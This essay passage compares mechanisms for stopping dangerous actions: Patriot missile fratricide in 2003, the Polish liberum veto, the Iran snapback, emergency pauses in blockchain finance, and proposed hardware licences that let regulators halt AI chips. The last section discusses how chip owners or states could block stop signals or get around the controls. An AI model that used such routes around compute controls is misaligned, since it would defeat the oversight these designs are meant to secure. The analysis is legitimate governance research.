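| A single attack by a semi-autonomous weapon | The operator who selects the target | The operator, if the weapon allows it after launch |
| A single attack by an active autonomous weapon | Nobody | An operator, if the design provides for supervision |

A high threshold for one decision can't replace a threshold for another. Three officials can judge from test results whether a drone usually tells tanks from tractors, but they can't know whether a farmer will be driving through the valley during a given attack. And if the drone mistakes one model of tractor for a tank, it will repeat the mistake in every operation they approved. An operator who approves each attack might catch the mistake, but only if they have time to look and a better picture than the drone has.

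Each decision also allows a different amount of time. Reviewing a weapon can take months and planning an operation can take days, so a second or third approval adds relatively little delay. A single attack may allow a few seconds. Requiring many approvals is reasonable for the slower decisions, but the power to stop has to exist during the attack itself, when people are killed.

### When stopping exposes the people being defended

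Air and missile defence is the hardest military case for making fire easy to stop. Artillery can usually pause and hit the same position ten minutes later, but if a missile defence battery stops while a missile is approaching, the missile lands. The battery has no safe state during an attack, because switching it off exposes everyone underneath.

A failure to stop a launch killed two British airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a US Army Patriot battery shot down their Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited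 the operators' view of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A day or so later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, which damaged the radar but injured nobody. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

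The last incident happened even though the Army had tried to make firing harder. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, Patriot crews were keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. When a false track of a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". Nobody ordered it to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the computer could launch once the launchers were ready. The officer thought a separate decision to fire was still needed, but lifting the standby was enough to allow a launch. Driverless taxis had a similar fault when they could move again after a collision without anyone's permission. After a restart, a system should still need approval for its next dangerous act.

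The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew 41,000 sorties in a month while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

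A rare error mattered because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the computer had misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been friendly aircraft. In a war with hundreds of enemy missiles and few friendly flights, the same computer's alarms would seldom be false.

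But leaving the defences off would also have killed people. The board counted eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, more than nine times as many people as Patriots killed by mistake in 2003. The Dhahran failure also shows a risk of never switching a defence off. A small timing error had grown while the battery ran continuously for more than 100 hours, and restarting the computer, which takes a minute or two, would have cleared it. A short, planned stop, with another battery covering the area, would have made the defence safer.

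Suppose one enemy missile in ten would kill 28 people in a building and the rest would kill nobody. An unopposed missile then kills 2.8 people on average, while shooting down a friendly two-seat aircraft kills two. By this count, a crew should hold fire only if the chance that the target is friendly exceeds 58 per cent. If every missile would kill 28 people, the threshold rises to 93 per cent. If a third of alarms are false, the crew should fire in both cases, although it would sometimes kill its own side's pilots. The calculation leaves out the aircraft's own value and the harm to a coalition whose pilots fear their allies' missiles, so the true thresholds are lower, but they are unlikely to be close to zero.

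Better information improves the choice more than a different stop threshold would. If a second check identified nine in ten of the friendly aircraft and never mistook a missile for a friendly aircraft, the share of alarms that are false would fall from 31 per cent to 4 per cent. A crew can also reasonably wait longer when the apparent threat is an anti-radiation missile than when it is a ballistic missile, because a crewed aircraft can resemble an anti-radiation missile for a few seconds but can't fly the path of a ballistic one. The case for waiting is stronger if the enemy isn't known to use anti-radiation missiles and the main target would be the battery's own radar.

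Air defence doctrine already allows stops of different sizes. A "hold fire" order can protect one aircraft while leaving the battery free to shoot at everything else. Crews must also, if possible, stop missiles already in flight from hitting that aircraft. One person should be able to give this order, because a mistake lets through at most one incoming missile. Taking the whole battery out of action during an attack should need a second person or a higher commander, because a single saboteur with that power could let an entire raid through. The exception is when the battery is firing at friendly forces and nobody can stop it target by target.

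The exemption in Directive 3000.09 only partly fits this reasoning. It lets supervised defences against fast or massed attacks skip the senior review, so they reach exposed troops sooner, and it requires that an operator be able to intervene. But it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, and the Patriot crews did not intend to shoot down a Tornado. Slow approval also puts soldiers at risk, because they have one defence fewer against drones while officials deliberate. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance on counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, described it as an attempt to reform the Pentagon's historically lengthy process for buying and fielding them. A quicker review could still require a reliable way to recognise friendly aircraft and a way to restart the system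 without it firing, both of which the Patriots lacked in 2003.

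## Vetoes held by one member: the Polish parliament and the Iran nuclear deal

An artillery commander can order a stubborn soldier to withdraw a mistaken call to stop firing. But in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, which covered much of eastern Europe until the late 1700s, one member of parliament could end a session, and by the late 1600s the others had no regular way to overrule him. This power was called the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto". In 2015 the UN Security Council gave each state in the Iran nuclear deal a comparable power, the "snapback", to end Iran's relief from sanctions. Both powers let a single member impose a stop that could last for years, but it was much easier to pay someone to use the Polish one.

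### How one deputy could end a session

Nobles in each district elected deputies to the parliament, the Sejm, and gave them instructions. Zielińska's essay on how the veto grew, *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, explains that the early sixteenth-century Sejm sought consensus but seldom let objectors wreck a session. Objectors who couldn't persuade the rest usually fell silent. If a province still refused, the new law didn't apply there until the province agreed to it. As late as the 1640s, anyone who wanted to break up a Sejm needed many supporters.

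In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let the Sejm sit beyond its legal time limit. The other deputies respected his objection, and the session ended without passing any laws. According to Zielińska, nobles came to accept that a lone objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to corrupt. In 1669 a deputy broke up a Sejm early for the first time, and in 1688 one collapsed before the deputies had chosen a speaker.

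The laws of a session formed a single package, so an objection to one law destroyed them all. A deputy who disliked a new tax could therefore cancel a court reform that everybody wanted. The stop threshold was one deputy, and the stop was permanent, with no override. A law could pass only if no deputy objected up to the last day of the session. The ransomware operation was similar, since any of seven officials could end it.

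The time limit also let a minority win by stalling. In 1746 opponents of the court dragged out the debates for six weeks, then refused to let anyone bring in the candles needed to continue after dark, and the Sejm dispersed with nothing done.

Zielińska counts the broken sessions up to 1696. The figures for the last reign in this table come from Perłakowski's (2021) session-by-session account in *Between Liberty and Crisis*.

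| King | Sejms | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Władysław IV (1632–48) | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| John Casimir (1648–68) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Michael (1669–73) | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| John III (1674–96) | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Augustus II (1697–1733) | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Augustus III (1734–63) | 14 | 13 | 93% |

From 1648 onwards, 40 of 70 Sejms failed. Some of these ran out of time or broke up in quarrels rather than being ended by a veto. The historian Jacek Jędruch blamed the veto for 32 of the 53 failures between 1573 and 1763.

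### Reasons and pretexts

Kucharski (2019), in *„Seym ten bez początku zaczął się, bez końca kończy się”*, a study of the Sejm of 1698, explains that a deputy who objected formally had to name an obstacle, and that the Sejm could resume once the others had removed it. The obstacle could be a pretext, but even a pretext gave the others something to negotiate about.

In 1698 deputies from Lithuania abandoned this convention. Their local assemblies had ordered them to break up the Sejm on its first day, whatever anyone offered. They told the king privately that they had sworn to do it and would lose their property, their honours and perhaps their lives if they failed. Many of their colleagues thought the objection illegal, but the session ended. In Kucharski's view, the veto could not be limited after that.

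The episode also shows that a veto holder who is not corrupt can still act against his own judgement, because threats from people at home worked as well as money.

### Who paid for vetoes

The magnates, the richest landowners, were the first to benefit from the veto. They competed with the king and with one another, and a productive Sejm might strengthen the king or a rival family. Many poorer nobles depended on a magnate's patronage, and Zielińska describes these clients shouting *sisto activitatem* ("I stop the proceedings") on their patrons' behalf.

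Foreign governments also came to use the veto. Kosińska's essay on this, *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, dates Russia's first known attempt to break a Sejm to 1718. It failed despite heavy spending on bribes, because the king and the nobles stood together. Russia then withdrew its troops and changed its methods. It promised magnates support against the king, spread rumours that he planned to rule as an absolute monarch, and built up a network of paid agents. In years when the Sejm met, Russia set aside about 20,000 roubles (roughly 10,000 ducats) for bribery, along with furs and jewels for presents. Sometimes its agents hired deputies to break up the session. The next three Sejms failed.

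In January 1719 Austria, Hanover and Saxony agreed to help push Russian troops out of Poland, but the Polish clauses needed approval from the Sejm, the Polish parliament. The session that was due to decide on the alliance collapsed. Kordel (2017), in a study of treaties between Poland's neighbours, attributes the collapse mainly to Russian and Prussian diplomats. In February 1720 Russia and Prussia promised each other to preserve the nobles' "liberties", chiefly the veto and the election of kings, and they repeatedly renewed the commitment in later treaties. France joined in from 1729, because it hoped to put its own candidate on the Polish throne and wanted nothing to change before the king died.

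The veto attracted buyers because they needed to bribe only one deputy. Suppose a chamber has 150 deputies, each with a 1 per cent chance of being for sale. The chance that at least one will sell is 78 per cent. If breaking up a session took five objectors, the chance of finding at least five would be about 2 per cent. A higher threshold would have helped less than this suggests, because a rich buyer could tempt more deputies by offering more, but five bribes cost more than one and are harder to hide.

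Money didn't always work, and it wasn't always necessary. Russia and Prussia failed again in 1724 and 1726, the second time because their envoys didn't cooperate, according to Perłakowski. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, who usually favoured reform, broke up a Sejm because they feared it would undo a division of estates that had benefited them. Stanisław Poniatowski, then a deputy, broke up the Sejm of 1762, the last to fall to the veto. He became king two years later and eventually helped to abolish the veto.

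### Ways round the veto

Nobles got around the veto mainly by forming a *confederation*, a sworn league with a particular purpose. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority, without the veto. When a deputy broke up the Sejm of 1696, the others formed a confederation almost at once and carried on.

Adjournment was a milder device. In 1718 the Sejm adjourned instead of closing, which preserved its laws and the deputies' mandates, and an adjournment in 1724 again frustrated Russia's plans. Deputies moved to ban the practice in 1726. Only one Sejm in the next thirty-seven years passed any laws.

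The king's side could also challenge a deputy's right to sit. In 1703 the Sejm excluded several deputies from western Poland when it checked their elections. This saved the session, which then worked efficiently and voted to enlarge the army to almost 50,000 men. But the exclusions also deepened a civil conflict, as many nobles from the region walked out and went over to the invading Swedes.

When Polish leaders planned in the 1740s to use a confederation to abolish the veto, Russia and Prussia threatened war, Zielińska writes. Reformers partly succeeded in 1764, when a confederated Sejm that met after the king's death introduced majority decisions on most economic and tax questions. Kosińska credits a trick that worked because Russia's veteran ambassador was ill and his replacement was inexperienced. Catherine the Great then forced the country to accept a treaty that guaranteed the veto.

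Catherine the Great supported the veto only as long as it was useful to her. In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to approve their seizure of Polish territory, and their supporters tried to form a confederation so that no single deputy could veto it. Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop them. Kosińska calls this perhaps the only attempt in the Sejm's history to use the veto as its defenders imagined, by one honest man among colleagues who had been bribed or frightened. Russia threatened to abolish the state entirely unless the Sejm ignored him, and the Sejm complied.

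A confederated Sejm adopted the constitution of 3 May 1791, which replaced the veto with majority rule. The constitution also banned confederations, which the Sejm no longer needed once it decided by majority. Russia invaded the following year, and in 1793 another confederated Sejm approved a second partition with Russian troops present. Majority rule is no safer than a veto that an ambassador can bribe one deputy to use if soldiers can intimidate the majority.

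### Did the veto ruin the country?

Defenders of the veto point to a different kind of corruption. The king appointed people to offices and lucrative estates, so he could buy a majority of the Sejm and use it to destroy the nobles' freedoms. Under a unanimity rule, he had to win over or silence everyone, which in the chamber of 150 deputies meant 150 people instead of 76. In 1660, while the royal court was preparing major reforms, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro argued that the right to object let a minority protect the constitution from a reckless majority.

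Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?*, is among the few modern historians with some sympathy for this view. She points out that the nobles enjoyed civil liberties when absolute monarchs ruled much of Europe, and regarded the veto as the strongest guarantee of free speech. She also distinguishes the veto from the older practice of general consent. The great majority of Sejms before 1652 ended successfully even though they needed everyone's agreement, because deputies argued, looked for compromises and postponed what they couldn't settle.

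Michał Dankowski, whose book she reviews, thinks the veto was a symptom of the nobles' lack of political awareness, though she finds his language superficial. The failed bribes of 1718, 1724 and 1726 give this explanation some support, since the veto did less damage when the king and the nobles agreed on what the country needed. Russia also used force, which no voting rule would have stopped. In 1733 it sent an army of 60,000 to put its own candidate on the throne.

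But Russia and Prussia wrote the veto into their treaties for half a century, which suggests they thought it made a difference. It let them exploit Poland's divisions with a few bribes instead of having to win a majority or send troops. The divisions came first, but the veto stopped the Sejm from repairing the damage.

The veto's defenders also assumed that stopping the Sejm was safe, because the existing laws would remain and at least nobody would lose any freedom. That was plausible for religion, where a majority might have persecuted a minority, but wrong for defence. Kordel notes that the Sejm of 1717 had limited the army to 24,000 men and provided money for only about half of them. Between 1738 and 1748, one Sejm after another met to enlarge the army, and all of them failed. Each failure left the country weaker, because its neighbours' armies kept growing.

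### The snapback in Resolution 2231

On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal between Iran and six other countries. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China, as permanent members of the Council, could veto an ordinary resolution to do so.

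The negotiators solved this by having the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another party. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. If the resolution failed, or the Council did nothing, the old sanctions returned.

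In the terms used for the seven officials, sanctions relief was the action under way, and its stop threshold was one. The vote could override a stop, but Britain, France and the United States could each veto it, so a permanent member could start the process and then prevent anyone from stopping it. Russia could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, but its veto could not keep the old ones from returning. Restoring relief would also be harder than ending it, because lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could block.

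### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and imposed its own sanctions on Iran. On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American resolution to extend an arms embargo that was about to expire. Six days later the United States tried to trigger the snapback.

The dispute was whether the United States still held the power. Its lawyers argued that Resolution 2231 listed it by name as a participant and that nothing in the text removed it from the list. Britain, France and Germany, which shared many American complaints about Iran, replied that a country couldn't leave a deal and remain a participant in it. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American move, and the Council's president declined to take further action.

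The Council held no vote on keeping the relief. If the complaint had been valid, the lack of a vote would have brought the sanctions back, and in September the United States announced that it had. Almost no other government agreed, and President Biden's administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The other members couldn't outvote the complaint, so they denied that the United States was entitled to make it, much as the Sejm had excluded deputies in 1703.

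The American argument had some basis, since the resolution named the United States and didn't mention withdrawal. A rule that lets one member stop something therefore has to specify how a member loses that power, or members will dispute who holds it when somebody uses it.

### The European snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. They had to act soon because their power to trigger it would end when Resolution 2231 expired, which was due to happen on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the agency in Cairo on 9 September, but the three governments thought Iran had not done enough.

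On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The resolution was five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension to allow more talks, which failed when every member voted as before (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions due to return on the evening of 27 September included an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missile development, asset freezes and travel bans (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*).

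UN News (2025) reported that Russia objected that the three governments had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had broken its terms by imposing sanctions of their own. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had forced Iran to reduce its compliance, and warned that a hasty vote could worsen the confrontation. Britain answered that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

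On Britain's reading, the snapback had almost as few conditions as the liberum veto. A state had to claim a serious breach, but no court or inspector had to confirm the claim. France supported its claim with successive IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal, and complained that Iran would not disclose where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran denied any breach. France's evidence helped persuade other members to vote with the three governments, but the sanctions would have returned without it, since Britain or France could have vetoed the resolution.

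Russia and Iran lost both votes and refused to recognise the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council, and Iran's foreign minister called any revival of the sanctions null and void. Britain replied that the UN Charter obliged every state to comply. But the Council relies on governments to enforce its sanctions, so a country that has lost the vote can still weaken them by continuing to trade.

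### Which veto was easier to abuse

| | Liberum veto | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| Who held it | Every deputy | Each state still in the deal |
| Could it be bought? | Yes, with cash, gifts or patronage | Less easily, because a government had to act in public |
| Reasons | Required in form, but a pretext was enough | A claim of serious breach, which nobody had to verify |
| Delay | None | 30 days |
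| How others responded | Persuasion, adjournment, confederations | Challenges to standing, a proposed extension, refusal to comply |

The liberum veto was easy for saboteurs to exploit. A buyer could choose among many deputies, hide the payment behind a quarrel about candles, and do it again at the next Sejm. Only six states remained in the Iran deal in 2025. If each had the same one in a hundred chance of abusing its power as the deputies in the earlier example, the probability that at least one would do so is 6 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the deputies. A government also has to defend its complaint to allies and voters, and can't pretend that somebody else made it.

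The snapback still gave a hostile member a lot of power. The United States tried to use it in 2020, when its government openly wanted to end the deal, and failed only because it had already left. If the United States had stayed in, it could have made the same complaint and vetoed any attempt to keep the sanctions relief. Choosing a few respectable veto holders reduces the risk of bribery, but it doesn't help when a holder's aims change after it receives the power.

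The 30-day delay gave diplomats a chance to negotiate, and the offer of an extension gave Iran something to gain by cooperating. The delay did little to restrain the complainants, who could wait until it ended. A delay protects against a wrongful stop only if someone else can examine the complaint and reject it before the delay ends. The negotiators could have required the IAEA to confirm a breach, for example, although Iran would then have gained by keeping inspectors out.

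Delay also works only when the danger develops slowly. A country takes months or years to build up a stock of enriched uranium, so waiting another 30 days for sanctions may be tolerable. But AI agents that have entered a hospital's network can do their damage in minutes, so they have to be halted before the case is examined.

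## Stops that expire and permissions that lapse

If a pause ends by itself, one person or a small group can be trusted to impose it before anyone has examined the case, because the expiry limits the harm a wrongful stop can do. Blockchain finance, where a thief can empty an account in minutes, relies on such pauses. Researchers have proposed the opposite arrangement for AI chips, in which a chip would work only while someone kept renewing its permission. If nobody acts, the financial program resumes but the chip halts, so a saboteur who can block a decision gains far more under the chip's rule.

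### Lido's single-use pause

Lido is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that takes deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency, and earns a return on them by helping to run the network. Programs called smart contracts hold the money. Changing these programs requires a vote among the holders of Lido's own token. The vote lasts days, and a thief who has found a bug could steal the money before it ends.

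Lido therefore gave a committee of six named people an emergency device called a GateSeal, which any three of them could use to pause withdrawals. According to Lido's *GateSeal*, each device worked only once, expired within a year even if unused, and could impose a pause of at most 14 days. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists the pause set for withdrawals as 11 days. Token holders could vote to extend the pause or end it early. Otherwise, withdrawals would resume after 11 days without anyone's approval.

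If each of the six committee members independently has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt (the figure used for the seven officials), the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.2 per cent. Three corrupt members could lock up everyone's money for 11 days but couldn't take any of it.

Lido's *Deposit Security Module* proposed that four of six committee members must sign before a deposit goes through, but that any one of them can halt deposits. Lido described the aim as "one-honest-participant safety against supermajority collusion". The lower threshold for stopping makes sense because a halted deposit, unlike a halted withdrawal, leaves the money with its owner.

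Lido based the length of the pause on how long a vote takes. It proposed twice the voters' reaction time plus one day. With a five-day vote, that gives 11 days, which allows for a second vote if too few people take part in the first. Lido then adopted Dual Governance, which delays the execution of votes by at least four days and sometimes blocks it for longer. Two votes and the minimum delay take 14 days, so the pause could end before the repair arrived. Lido's remedy was a second committee that could make a pause indefinite while Dual Governance was holding up decisions. This takes five signatures out of six, but the members Lido lists are the same six people as on the first committee. If members fail independently, five corrupt members are about 1,200 times less likely than three, but requiring five signatures gives no extra protection if someone has stolen all their keys.

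Nobody triggered a GateSeal in three years, according to Lido's 2026 *CircuitBreaker* proposal to replace them. Lido had deliberately made the yearly renewal a nuisance, an "inconvenience bomb" to push voters towards a permanent solution. But each new contract added to the renewal work, and one supporter of the replacement pointed out that any gap between expiry and renewal left the money unprotected. Lido deployed the new system that spring, and the last GateSeal on its list was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

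Lido's *CircuitBreaker* documentation sets the pause at 21 days, which covers 14 days of voting and delay plus a week for analysis. Token holders can change this to anything from 5 to 60 days. A committee that pauses a contract can't end the pause, and it immediately loses its power over that contract. Only a full vote can restore that power. A committee must also send a signal, called a heartbeat, at least once a year, or it loses all its powers and can't restore them itself.

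The heartbeat exists because people who haven't used an emergency power for three years may have lost their keys or lost interest. In a drill in June 2024, the whole committee assembled and completed a simulated pause in 25 minutes, according to Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm.

### Optimism's guardian

Optimism runs a network on top of Ethereum. Optimism's pause stops people from withdrawing money to Ethereum, but the network keeps processing transactions. The Security Council acts as Guardian and can start, extend or lift a pause. It can also appoint a deputy, whose signature alone is enough to start a pause under the *Deputy Pause Module*. The deputy can't lift or reset the pause, and the council can dismiss the deputy at any time.

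A pause expires after about three months. Nobody can then pause the same network again until the council resets the mechanism or restarts the expired pause. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* describes how to double the time by pausing one network and then, shortly before that pause expires, pausing all the networks. A hostile deputy could freeze withdrawals for six months this way, but only if the council did nothing throughout. A permanent freeze requires 75 per cent of the council.

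Misuse by the council itself is harder to punish. Replacing the Guardian requires a contract upgrade signed by both the Security Council and the Optimism Foundation, so a council that abused the pause could block its own replacement by refusing to sign. Lido's committee has no such protection, because its power ends automatically when the committee uses it.

### The Arbitrum freeze

On 18 April 2026 attackers took tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, another service that invests ether, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth $71.1 million, ended up on Arbitrum, a network like Optimism's. Arbitrum's Security Council froze them about two days after the theft, saving roughly a quarter of the total. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26pm Eastern time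 on 21 April, but the freeze must have happened a day earlier, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26am on 21 April.

The council rewrote the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that it could send an instruction as if from the thief's address. With that instruction it moved the ether to another address, and then it restored the original contract. The freeze has no expiry date, and only a further vote can release the ether.

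| System | Who can impose a stop | Time limit | Who can extend or lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido's GateSeal | Three of six committee members | 14 days at most | Token holders; five of the six could extend it while votes were blocked |
| Lido's CircuitBreaker | A committee that token holders appoint | 21 days at present | Token holders |
| Optimism's pause | The Security Council or one deputy | About three months, or six in two steps | The Security Council |
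| Arbitrum's freeze | Nine of twelve council members | None | Token holders |

Most people who replied to Arbitrum's notice approved of the rescue, but several disputed the power the council had used. Robby Greenfield, who gave the nine-of-twelve figure, called it the right decision but objected that the same method could be used to impersonate any address that uses the contract. He wanted an explicit scope and sunset clauses. Another commenter complained that the council had published no criteria for bypassing a vote. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) noted that the council had acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity, and a third commenter asked whether the authorities had to request such an action. A defender replied that the council had acted within a narrow scope and left the release of the money to a vote.

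The defender's description fits what the council did in April, but the same method could have been used on money that wasn't stolen. Lido's committee can't misuse its power this way because it can't move anyone's funds, though it also couldn't have singled out the thief. The council's freeze required a much more dangerous power but affected only one address, whereas a pause like Lido's or Optimism's stops everyone's withdrawals. Using a pause to protect the $71 million would have locked out thousands of innocent people.

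### Chips that stop when nobody renews them

The proposed AI chip would carry a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. A secure processor next to the chip would check its work against a set of rules and could block it. One such check is a licence. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how it would work:

1. A regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip measures out its work.
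2. The chip checks the signature, and checks that nobody has used the licence before.
3. It adds the cycles to a meter, which runs down as the chip works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would need about 3.9 quadrillion cycles for a month of continuous use. An owner could leave the chip idle and save up its allowance, which a secure clock would prevent. The chip needs no internet connection because the owner can deliver the file by any means.

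A regulator could send a signal ordering a chip to stop, but the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is refusing to renew a licence the chip needs to keep running. Blocking messages doesn't help the owner then, because the chip stops unless it receives a renewal with a signature the owner can't forge. A furnace valve that a spring shuts when the current fails works on the same principle, but the chip's designers expect deliberate interference.

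Stopping a chip by letting its licence expire takes time. If licences last three months and the regulator discovers a dangerous use at a random moment, the chip will run for another six weeks on average. Shorter licences stop it sooner but have to be delivered more often, which is a burden for owners who keep their chips offline for security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests one-way data links, which could deliver licences without letting any data out.

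The rules would also need updating, and the chip would accept a change only if *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. It would count each party once, much as the Minuteman silos ignored a second vote from the same launch centre. The number of signatures needed could depend on the change. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, for example, while adjusting a limit within an agreed range might take a smaller majority. An update could even change who the parties are.

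*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licences of this kind in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on the largest AI training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a stricter version, in which a verifier must approve each job before the chip runs it, and rates it as moderately feasible within two to five years.

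### One approver's veto over an industry

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work out how governments might share control of such chips. In their basic design, the approvers are major states or blocs, and all of them must sign every change to the rules, which protects each of them from rules aimed at it. Chip owners might ignore a new rule if they could keep the old one, so each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, and a chip without a newer version locks.

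If the approvers can't agree on the next version, every chip stops. One approver could refuse to sign until the others gave it what it wanted, as a single deputy could in the Polish Sejm. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility, in which a state secretly gets around the controls on its own chips and then withholds its signature to disable everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie's own model of an AI race between two powers suggests how tempting it could be to break an agreement. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, losing is worth nothing, and an unrestricted race has a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that is also worth nothing. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, a state that breaks away and wins with probability *p* can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, which is more than 1 only if *p* is above about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would usually keep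 *p* below that, but it might well be higher for a state whose rivals' chips had all just locked.

The simplest of their answers is to require fewer approvers to extend the existing rules than to change them. But if a single signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder, but with three approvers, two could combine against the third. Chips could also prove to outsiders which version they were running, although a state might claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

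Another answer is to accept the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone, so arguably its development should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. The argument is strongest for research, where a halt mostly causes delay. It is weak for a hospital that would lose the model it uses to read scans because of an unrelated dispute between two governments. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest applying the veto only to chips used for research and development, and letting chips that run finished models continue under rules that prevent research. This depends on the secure processor distinguishing the two kinds of work, even when the owner tries to disguise one as the other.

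Those chips would revert to a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of permissions that applies when a chip's licence or current rules expire. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside, along with particular jobs that an authority had permanently approved, such as running a named model with its safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights. If authorities approved the most popular models, most chips in everyday use might not need a licence.

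The baseline is a protection because nobody can take its permissions away, but this makes it hard to repair. Nobody can force owners to install a fix when a bug turns up, and a model that looked safe when it was approved might prove dangerous a year later. It is difficult to decide how much the baseline should allow, because generous permissions leave little to govern and meagre ones differ little from a lockout. Aarne and Petrie expect the technique to be too difficult for early versions of the chips. They also doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely, even if its hospitals kept working.

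### What a saboteur gains

Suppose each of the seven officials in the ransomware operation can stop the agents once, for one day, and each has a 0.05 chance of being corrupt. Sabotage then delays the operation by an average of 7 × 0.05, or about a third of a day. If any one official can instead stop the agents permanently, there is a 0.30 chance that somebody ends the operation, an average loss of 6.3 days of work if it happens at the start.

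If the agents need fresh signatures from all seven officials every morning, one corrupt official can end the operation by not signing. The loss is as large as with the permanent stop, and bad faith is harder to prove, because an official who pauses the agents has to do something colleagues can see and question, while one who fails to sign can say the paperwork is still under review. Honest officials can also stop the agents by accident. If each of the seven has a one in a hundred chance of missing a given morning, the agents will be idle on about one morning in fifteen.

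The harm depends on how many signatures a renewal needs. If *k* of *n* people must renew, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the action by doing nothing. Suppose five governments renew the chips' rules every three months, and each has a one in a hundred chance of failing to sign each time. If all five must sign, the chance of a lockout is 18 per cent in the first year and 87 per cent over ten years. If three are enough, the ten-year chance is about one in 2,500.

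Aarne and Petrie describe an extreme version of this, in which a licence needs a signature from only one of several major states, so anyone's chips are disabled only if all of those states refuse to sign. A lone saboteur could no longer disable chips by withholding a signature, but the licence would also lose most of its power to stop dangerous training, since a state training a dangerous model could keep renewing its own licence.

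### Repeated stops, badly timed stops and dangers that last

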